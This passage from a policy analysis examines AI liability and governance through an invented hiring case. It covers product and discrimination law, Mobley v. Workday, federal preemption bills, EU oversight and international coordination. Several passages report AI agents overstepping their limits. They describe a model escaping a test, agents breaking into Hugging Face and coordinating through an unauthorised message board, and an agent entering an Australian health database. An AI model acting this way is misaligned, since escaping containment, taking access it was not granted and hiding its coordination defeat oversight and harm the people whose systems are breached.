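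| Strict product liability | A defect in a product caused injury or property damage, however careful the maker was | Losing a job opportunity is neither |
| Discrimination | A practice disproportionately excluded a protected group, even if nobody intended it | Carers are not usually a protected group |
| Contract | Someone broke a promise to her and caused her a loss | None of the three firms promised her anything |

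Discrimination law is Boyle's best chance. She could argue that women are more likely to leave work to care for relatives, so a penalty for career gaps puts them at a disadvantage. In the United States, Harrow could reply that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Boyle could still win by showing that Harrow had refused a less harmful alternative. In the EU, once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, Harrow has to prove there was none. In both places she needs data about other applicants, which Harrow and Pellworth hold.

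Much of the argument about negligence concerns foreseeability. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that only the *kind* of harm needs to be foreseeable. On this view, a system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a company can't use it as an excuse. They seem right about familiar harms such as bias in hiring software, which no seller in 2026 can plausibly claim to be unaware of.

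Contracts mostly matter between the firms that sign them. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask suppliers how they test for bias and to require promises about discrimination and data in the contract. Large employers may get these promises, but Harrow may have to accept Pellworth's standard terms.

### Two European directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it can hold the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Pellworth and Quillon could therefore both be liable for the same injury, and neither could use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

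A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

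None of this helps Boyle, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped Boyle. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what it would cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof, which would limit Boyle's loss from the withdrawal. But she has to find some facts before the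 burden shifts, and court-ordered disclosure would have helped her do that.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on a system builder's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

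Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. An agent here is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, not an AI agent. The law firm Proskauer reports that the court dismissed the first version of the case in January 2024 because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. In July 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's software decide which applicants to reject and which to interview, a job they would normally do themselves.

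The court was worried about a gap in the law. Before ruling, it asked whether anyone would be liable if a supplier knowingly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. An employer that didn't know about the filter would have had no intention to discriminate, and the supplier that did would escape liability if the law didn't cover suppliers. The court rejected Mobley's claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, but allowed his claim about disproportionate effects to proceed.

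In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test at that stage a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

The most recent ruling came on June 22, 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss California-law claims from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history. Boyle's complaint is similar, although her gap came from her father's needs, not her own disability. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants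 on procedural grounds.

In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age collective. Workday says its customers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

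That comparison is weak evidence. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. About 92% of applications led to no offer, so most people would report rejection or silence whether or not a feature had made their chances considerably worse. Workday's argument about who was scored is stronger. The plaintiffs need records of which tool processed which application, and their expert could not analyse age because the data from Workday did not include it.

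Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. If the plaintiffs lose their right to sue as a group, most will probably give up, because suing a large company over one rejection is rarely worth the cost.

Even a complete victory for the agency theory might not make a company like Quillon liable, because the theory depends on an employer handing over part of its hiring. Harrow handed that work to Pellworth and has probably never dealt with Quillon.

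### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general have sued a model developer directly. Eight of them filed suit against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, from the news site Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

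California sued OpenAI on November 16. Blycha and colleagues summarise the complaint as alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its safety. The case arose from alleged cyberattacks, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

An attorney general has investigative powers that a private claimant lacks, and can often seek penalties without proving that a particular person lost money. But these suits won't show how to divide liability along a chain, because OpenAI both developed the models and operates ChatGPT. California's suit matters more for frontier development because, if it succeeds, a state could hold a developer responsible for a badly contained test without a new frontier law. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue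 developers, according to Law360.

### A claim for $1.2 million

Suppose a court awards $1.2 million to a group of applicants whom Harrow rejected. It finds Pellworth 60% at fault, for instructing the model to favour continuous experience, and Harrow 40% at fault, for rejecting people without reading their applications. Pellworth's contract with Harrow caps its liability at $100,000. The calculation needs several legal assumptions:

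- The applicants sue only Harrow, and the law makes Harrow pay the whole award.
- Harrow could normally recover Pellworth's share from Pellworth.
- The cap is valid and applies to that recovery.
- Pellworth can pay, and there are no legal costs, fines or insurance.

Without the cap, Pellworth would repay 60% of the award, or $720,000, and Harrow would bear the other $480,000. The cap limits Pellworth's payment to $100,000, so Harrow bears $1.1 million, about 92% of the award, despite being 40% at fault.

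| | Pellworth bears | Harrow bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $720,000 | $480,000 |
| Cap, and applicants sue only Harrow | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Cap, but applicants sue both, and each firm owes only its own share | $720,000 | $480,000 |

The cap makes no difference in the last row because the applicants never agreed to it, so *Mobley* matters to employers as well as applicants. If applicants can sue the builder directly, the builder's contract with the employer no longer protects it from their claims.

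The assumptions can easily fail. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1981, in *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union*, that an employer liable under the main federal employment discrimination statute has no right to make others who were at fault share the cost. Harrow could then recover only what Pellworth promised in the contract, which might be nothing. Some courts refuse to enforce a cap when the supplier acted deliberately or with gross carelessness, which could help Harrow.

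The cap also gives Pellworth less reason to prevent harm. Suppose correcting the product would have cost Pellworth $300,000. A company that expected to pay $720,000 would correct it, but one that expected to pay $100,000 might not, unless enough other customers were likely to claim. Harrow has the stronger reason to act but can't change the instructions. Caps are still useful, since without them a small builder might not be able to buy insurance or stay in business. Legislators could allow caps for ordinary failures but forbid them for discrimination that the supplier caused and could have found by testing.

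### Whether model developers should pay

Quillon doesn't appear in these calculations, although its model might have caused the problem. The main argument for making it liable is that it otherwise has little reason to correct a defect that its customers share. A developer that might have to pay for a hidden weakness also has more reason to look for it and warn people. Liability would also help when a builder is too small to pay.

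The usual objection to making Quillon answer for decisions it couldn't foresee is that it might forbid the riskier uses. If it earned $50,000 a year from Pellworth but expected $200,000 a year in claims from rejected applicants, it would do better to ban hiring products. Pellworth might then switch to a worse model from a developer that no court can reach. Harrow might also take less care if it expected Quillon to pay for its mistakes.

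The objection is strongest for models that anyone can download. Their developers can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, and they usually get no fee to cover the risk, so they might stop releasing such models. That would be a loss for builders. Punzi and colleagues note that an open model lets builders produce evidence about how it reaches a score, which a closed model does not.

EU law already makes allowances for open release. The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The AI Act exempts most open-source models from the duty to give builders documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. The liability exclusion makes sense, but the documentation exemption is harder to defend because a developer only has to write a description once, no matter how many people download the model.

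American product law's rule for component makers offers a sensible compromise. Broadly, the maker of a sound component is not liable for a dangerous finished product unless it was substantially involved in designing how the component fitted into that product. Under this rule, Quillon would be liable if a defect in its model penalised career gaps, but not if the penalty came from Pellworth's instructions. It is hard to decide when a general-purpose model is defective, however, because a model can be bad at ranking dispatchers but excellent at everything its developer advertised.

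Once reports from several builders have shown Quillon that its model penalises career gaps, Quillon can no longer call the harm unforeseeable. A law could make developers liable if they advertise a model as suitable for hiring without testing it, hide a weakness they know about, or fail to investigate credible reports. It would need to treat developers as knowing what is in the reports they ignore, because otherwise they could reduce their risk of liability by not reading them. For a downloadable model, the developer's duty could be to publish a warning and a corrected version, since it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

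Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the organisation using the AI, and would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft, which supplies AI to many such organisations, funded their work, but their proposal would leave suppliers with more responsibility than most contracts do now.

### When an AI agent acts between the firms

Reed and colleagues distinguish between setting a goal, which the user does, and choosing how to reach it, which an AI agent does. Because the agent makes that choice, a supplier's information goes out of date faster. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had an AI agent run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A builder that had seen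 only the results from Anthropic's offices would have learned little about how the system would perform at the newspaper.

An agent can also make the legal roles unclear. Suppose Harrow tells a general-purpose assistant to "find us a good dispatcher", and the assistant, without being told how, scores and ranks applicants. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. Harrow should probably count as the provider because it gave the assistant a hiring task, but the Act's drafters were not thinking of software that chooses its own methods.

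People outside the chain need a simpler rule, since they can't see any of this. Courts have so far been unreceptive to companies that blame their software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. For contracts, Reed and colleagues point to a United Nations model law that binds the user of an automated system to the transactions the system makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was doing something unintended. Under that rule, Harrow would have to pay if its agent bought one job advertisement too many, but not if it bought 5,000, because the job site should have realised that the order was unintended and checked with Harrow.

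Blycha and colleagues leave open whether whoever deploys an agent should be strictly liable, and warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they can't manage or insure the risk. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person, using a technical system they designed. Legislators could get much of the benefit from two simpler duties. An agent that deals with outsiders should identify the company behind it, and that company should log the agent's actions and the instructions each firm gave it. The agent's own account of its reasons is less useful because, as Reed and colleagues note, such explanations can be plausible and still have no connection with the truth.

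In the earlier example, an agent logged into a job site with an old password. The job site should be able to claim from Harrow, which sent the agent, without first working out whose software was at fault. Harrow could then use the log to recover the money from Pellworth, and Pellworth from Quillon. But if each contract caps liability at $100,000, Harrow will bear most of a large loss.

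## Dividing authority between central and local governments

Harrow Freight hires in Denver and Rotterdam, so Colorado, the United States, the Netherlands and the EU could all make rules about the software that rejected Teresa Boyle. They could also make rules about Quillon's next model. Some of those rules need a central government's authority, while others are better left to a state or a member country.

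### Reasons to centralise

Harm from frontier models crosses borders easily. A model that escapes a test in California may break into servers in Virginia or France, and California's legislators don't answer to voters in either place. Boyle's rejection, by contrast, mostly affected Boyle, who had applied for a job in the state whose legislature wrote the hiring rules.

Expertise in frontier models is scarce, and Bullock argues that the federal government has far more capacity for complicated rulemaking than any state. New York gave rulemaking power over frontier developers to its Department of Financial Services, which Bullock doubts can regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as the U.S. Commerce Department could. Inspecting Harrow takes more ordinary skills. The inspector has to read a software log, question a recruiter and know the local employment law.

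National security is another reason for central control, since a state official probably wouldn't know that a foreign government was trying to steal Quillon's weights unless the federal government shared the intelligence. This reason doesn't extend to consequential decisions such as how a haulage company hires dispatchers, which officials can investigate without a security clearance.

State frontier laws still differ fairly little, although politicians talk most about having one rule for a model that, like Quillon's, is sold in every state. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer that always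 reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Differences between states would be a much worse problem if one state made developers publish a test result that another made them keep secret.

Differences between state laws are harder on Pellworth, which has few lawyers, than on a frontier developer. Suppose thirty states have their own laws on hiring software, and complying with each costs a seller $40,000 a year. A builder with sales of $10 million would spend $1.2 million, or 12% of its revenue. A developer with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.006% of its revenue on thirty frontier laws that cost the same. The FRONTIER Act would relieve the developer of state laws but do almost nothing for the builder.

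### Reasons to leave power with states and member countries

Rules about consequential decisions have to fit other local law. A Dutch employer that wants to dismiss someone generally needs that person's consent or the approval of a public agency or court, while a Colorado employer usually needs neither approval nor a reason. A rule against using hiring scores to choose whom to lay off would therefore matter much more in Colorado.

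Local laws also let governments experiment. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every other state had one. The experiment succeeded, but it left companies with fifty versions of the rule because Congress never passed a general one. Colorado's first AI law failed but did little harm, because the state replaced it before it took effect. Congress might have taken years to replace a similar federal law.

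Finally, states can act when the central government doesn't. Banking is a cautionary example of taking that power away. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted them from many state lending laws, including laws against predatory mortgages. After the mortgage crisis, Congress narrowed the regulator's power to grant such exemptions.

Most of these considerations favour central rules for frontier development and local rules for decisions about people, but the danger of inaction applies to both. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier safety and federal officials then neglected it, nobody else in the country could step in. Congress therefore has a good case for displacing state frontier laws only once a working federal one is in place.

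### What a president can do without Congress

In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call "preemption". Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute. Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, or that Congress has taken over a whole field of regulation. Where Congress hasn't acted, states have a lot of freedom, even if their rules affect the rest of the country. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

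In 2025, Congress considered broadly preempting state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, shortened to five in a later compromise. It would have blocked state laws on both frontier AI and hiring without setting federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

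President Trump then tried other means, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when state laws that force changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception.

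An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. EPIC has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since that order and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That claim is slightly too broad, because an agency can override state law by regulation if Congress has given it that power, though no federal statute clearly does so for AI in general. The lawsuit against Colorado is a more serious threat to the states, because a court can strike down a state law.

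In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress pass a law to stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, and penalising developers for other people's crimes. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children. The framework also recommended that Congress not create a new federal AI regulator and rely instead on existing agencies.

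### The June draft and the slaughterhouse case

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), released in June, was the first bipartisan attempt at such a statute. It would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as "the acts performed or directed by a developer" before a model's deployment, including choosing training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States would have kept general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence claims, and rules on what happens from deployment onwards.

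The phrase "any artificial intelligence model" covers a small hiring model as well as a frontier one. That matters because many state laws don't neatly separate development from deployment, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. For example, a hiring law might require a risk assessment before anyone sells the product.

Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would interpret them. He expects judges to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording, and cites the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had told slaughterhouses not to process pigs that couldn't walk, and had also banned the sale of their meat. The state defended the sales ban as a rule about sales, but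 the Court struck it down because it effectively told slaughterhouses what to do. If the ban had survived, any state could have avoided the federal statute by rewriting its slaughterhouse rules as sales bans.

California defended similar bans on selling pork in court, losing in 2012 and winning in 2023. The main difference was that Congress had written a preemption clause for slaughterhouses but not for pig farms.

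Under the June draft, a state might have replaced the rule "test every hiring model for bias before release" with "sell no hiring model that its developer failed to test before release". By the reasoning in *Harris*, the draft would displace both rules. Under Bullock's general test, the draft would probably displace any law that companies could realistically comply with only by changing how they develop models.

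Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law on decisions. This seems too confident. Harrow can post a notice, explain a rejection and arrange a human review without anyone retraining a model, so most of Colorado's law survives Bullock's own test. The draft also expressly protected state rules on offering and using AI products. Colorado's requirement that developers give their customers technical documentation is more likely to be displaced. Bullock is more cautious about state laws on chatbots and children, but the argument for displacement is stronger there, because an operator may be unable to make a chatbot safe for a twelve-year-old without training it differently.

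Trahan's office told Roll Call (2026) that, besides frontier laws, the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, a law on identifying AI-generated content. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* argued that states would largely keep their authority over deployment, but raised the question of where development ends. If lawyers can't agree on which laws a clause displaces, companies will face several years of lawsuits over it before they have a uniform rule.

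The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes another objection, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling stops them from setting stricter rules. The draft's ceiling would have expired after three years, but so would its system of outside audits.

### The FRONTIER Act's narrower list

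The sponsors collected comments for seven weeks and then narrowed the preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the revised bill on July 23 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Section 9 of the July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would stop states from requiring developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits of how they manage it, or report incidents. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes this as matching preemption to the "governance functions" that the federal law would take over. States would keep their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, their laws protecting minors, and control over what their own agencies buy.

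| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, on frontier safety | Displaced for three years | Displaced, with no end date |
| California AB 2013, on training data | Displaced | Probably survives, because it isn't about catastrophic risk |
| Colorado SB 26-189, on decisions | Disputed | Survives |
| Laws on chatbots and children | Disputed | Survive |

This is a much better way to draw the line. A court would have to decide only whether a state law requires one of three listed things, not where development stops. A state could even make Pellworth test its hiring model for bias before selling it, because hiring bias isn't a catastrophic risk.

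Section 9 of the bill bars "new substantive obligations", which a court might read as only those that states create after the bill passes. That reading would leave the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois in force, although Trahan's summary names those three laws as the clause's targets.

Section 9 would also take effect too early. It would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. If the clause did displace California's law, developers could spend months with no enforceable duty to publish frameworks or report incidents.

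Small models would permanently lack a reporting requirement, because states could not require reports of safety or security incidents involving an AI model of any size, while the federal duty would cover only frontier models. If someone stole the weights of the coding model made by Larch, the invented company that trains small but capable models, federal law would not require Larch to report the theft, and no state could. Congress could fix both this and the timing problem by ending a state duty only when a matching federal duty begins, and only for the developers that the federal duty covers.

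A separate section displaces more state law by limiting lawsuits against the licensed verifiers who would assess the largest developers. If a catastrophe followed a careless assessment, injured people could sue the verifier only in federal court, where they would have to prove willful misconduct, rather than negligence, by clear and convincing evidence. This limit has little to do with making rules uniform, and it removes one of the verifier's main reasons to be careful.

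State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the federal rules, but if the federal government sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait until the federal one ended. A slow or poorly pursued federal case could therefore delay a better one from California.

Trahan's November revision would let states keep stronger laws, making the federal rules a minimum standard. Developers would lose some uniformity, though not much while state laws remain so similar. In return, California could tighten its rules if the Commerce Department neglected the federal ones. The November version is better as long as nobody knows how seriously federal officials would take their duties.

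### What is law and what is only proposed

| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Enacted |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted, but a court order prevents enforcement for now |
| December 2025 executive order | In effect, but binds only federal agencies |
| March 2026 White House framework | A recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 draft | Never introduced |
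| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, not passed |
| Trahan's November revision | A proposal without Obernolte's formal support |

No federal statute specifically preempts state AI laws, and a company would take a considerable risk by ignoring those laws in the hope that Congress will preempt them. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. President Trump could still veto a standard that he thought left the states too much power.

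### Brussels and the national authorities

The EU's division of labour owes something to its experience with privacy law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads most cross-border cases. Many large American technology companies chose Ireland, and critics complained for years that Irish enforcement was slow. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 because a board of European regulators had instructed it to impose a fine.

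The AI Act avoids this bottleneck for general-purpose models by assigning their oversight to the European Commission's AI Office. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring products. If one company provides both a model and a system built on it, the AI Office oversees both. The July 2026 amendment strengthened the office's authority over these systems and extended it to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

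The amendment also made exceptions. Even when the same company makes the model and the system, national authorities still supervise AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used by financial institutions or in law enforcement, border control and the courts.

The supervisor of a scoring product therefore depends on who made it and who uses it:

| Product | Who oversees the product | Who oversees the model |
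|---|---|---|
| Pellworth's hiring product, built on Quillon's model | Dutch authority | AI Office |
| A hiring product that Quillon builds on its own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A credit-scoring product that Quillon builds on its own model, used by a Dutch bank | Dutch financial supervisor | AI Office |

Suppose an applicant in Rotterdam complains about Pellworth's product in 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun. The Dutch authority tests the product and traces a penalty for career gaps to Quillon's model, over which it has no direct power. If the authority can't get the information it needs from Quillon, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply, within 30 days, whatever information the Office considers relevant.

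Correcting the defect is harder. The Dutch authority can order Pellworth to correct its product or take it off the market. The AI Office can act against Quillon if Quillon has broken one of the rules for models, but those rules mostly concern documentation and systemic risk. Lawyers could argue that a bias spread across thousands of employers is a systemic risk, because the Act's definition mentions fundamental rights. They could also argue that it isn't, because the definition ties such risks to a model's most advanced capabilities, and a bias against career gaps is not an advanced capability. If the second argument were accepted, Pellworth would have to repair a defect that came from Quillon, while every other company building on Quillon's model went on selling products with the same defect.

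The EU could close this gap by requiring the AI Office to investigate whenever authorities in two or more countries trace a fault to the same model, and letting it order a correction. It should also be concerned about the national authorities, because many member countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs and an authority without staff can't trace faults to a model.

### Regulators that already have the power

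Agencies that do not specialize in AI already have much of the local knowledge needed to write rules for consequential decisions. In the United States, the division of their authority between central and local governments varies by sector.

| Area | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces discrimination law | Civil rights agencies enforce state laws, which are sometimes broader |
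| Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank regulators supervise lenders | Banking departments and attorneys general supervise or sue lenders |
| Insurance | Plays a small part | Insurance departments do most of the work |
| Health care | The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, including software | License doctors and regulate many health insurers |

These regulators can handle many ordinary cases without a new AI law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires a lender that refuses someone a loan to give specific reasons, even when it used complex software to decide. A credit regulator also knows what a good reason looks like, which machine-learning experts might not.

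States can agree on a rule without Congress, as they have in insurance, which federal law has left mostly to them since 1945. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners wrote a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and more than twenty states have adopted it. States could also agree on a rule for hiring software, which would help Pellworth more than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

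Employment is a better example of why states need their own powers. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based on unintentional discrimination, which is Boyle's best argument. She could still sue under federal law, but she would have to pay for an investigation that the agency might once have done. A state civil rights agency can still take up such a case under state law.

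The FTC can act against both developers and deployers of AI because it enforces a general statutory ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it used this statute against a developer, making Everalbum, a photo app, delete models that the company had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it used the same statute against a deployer, banning Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years after the pharmacy chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

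The FTC is now applying that statute to frontier developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The government may learn more about the summer's break-ins from this inquiry than it has from any published safety framework, and the inquiry didn't require a new law.

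The statute is a poor substitute for frontier rules, however. The FTC must show a misleading claim or omission to prove deception, so a developer that promises little faces little risk of a deception case. It must show a substantial injury to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs to prove unfairness. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and it has no authority over banks or most nonprofits. Boyle, who was applying for a job and not buying anything, may not count as a consumer.

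The FTC's priorities also change with the administration. In December 2025 it cancelled its year-old order against Rytr, which sells AI writing software, after reviewing it under the president's AI policy. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and don't take instructions from the White House. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would keep those general laws in force. A state could therefore still sue Quillon for lying about its safety tests, even if Congress had barred the state from making Quillon publish them.

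## Deciding what needs international agreement

On September 23, 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia has no power to inspect a developer's tests in California, no matter how the US federal government and the states divide the work between them.

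But treaties take years to negotiate, and countries that dislike them can stay out, so it makes sense to check first whether national law could do the job. A matter needs international agreement if at least one of these is true:

- harm crosses a border, and the country that suffers it can't prevent it alone
- one country's restraint achieves little because another country carries on
- governments won't trust the facts unless they establish them together

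A model's use across a border doesn't by itself call for international agreement. Quillon's model crosses a border whenever Harrow's Rotterdam depot uses Pellworth's product, but the Netherlands can protect its applicants by regulating Harrow and Pellworth.

### Frontier models, chips and Boyle's application

When a model escapes from a test, people abroad may suffer harm that their own governments couldn't have prevented. But the United States can make developers contain their tests without China's agreement. Hugging Face is an American company, so containment would benefit Americans whatever China did. Australia mainly needs other governments to warn it promptly.

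Slowing development is different because its benefit depends on whether other countries slow down too. To use invented figures, suppose a six-month pause by American developers would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% if Chinese developers also paused, but only to 1.9% if they didn't. Americans would give up about the same amount either way, but the pause would reduce the risk ten times as much if both countries took part. The United States would therefore want a promise from China and some way to check that China was keeping it.

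Export controls on chips also depend on other countries, but only a few. American limits would achieve less if Dutch and Japanese companies freely sold China the machines for making its own chips. These few supplier countries can agree on this without a world body. The controls also need help from countries that host data centres, because a Chinese company can rent chips that it isn't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

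Boyle's case needs no international agreement. Colorado can regulate Harrow's hiring in Denver, and weak rules there wouldn't stop the Netherlands from enforcing strict ones in Rotterdam. Oweke argues in *Who is accountable when AI goes global* that the patchwork of AI standards can create or worsen harm across borders, and that a central coordinating mechanism could help. Coordination would help a Dutch regulator trace a fault to an American developer, but what the regulator needs is an agreement to share evidence, which is much easier to negotiate than a common hiring law.

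| Matter | Harm from abroad that a country can't prevent alone | Depends on other countries' restraint | Facts needed jointly | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from a test | Yes | Only partly | Yes, after an incident | Warnings and shared investigation |
| Limits on training | Yes | Yes | Yes | A binding agreement with inspections |
| Chip exports | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, on where the chips are | Agreement among suppliers and hosts |
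| Boyle's rejection | No | No | Rarely | National law |

### Who does the international work now

The existing bodies perform four functions: scientific assessment, shared testing, standards and binding commitments.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, serve until February 2029 and must report every year. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported. The panel has no power to inspect anyone or tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI.

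The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. A yearly report is slow for this subject. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's shorter briefs may be more useful. One described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

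The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and has a narrower scope. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI and doesn't recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that distrusts one may also distrust the other.

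A network of national AI institutes carries out shared testing. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so China is not a member. The network has run three joint testing exercises and published a guide to automated testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but it can't make a developer hand over a model.

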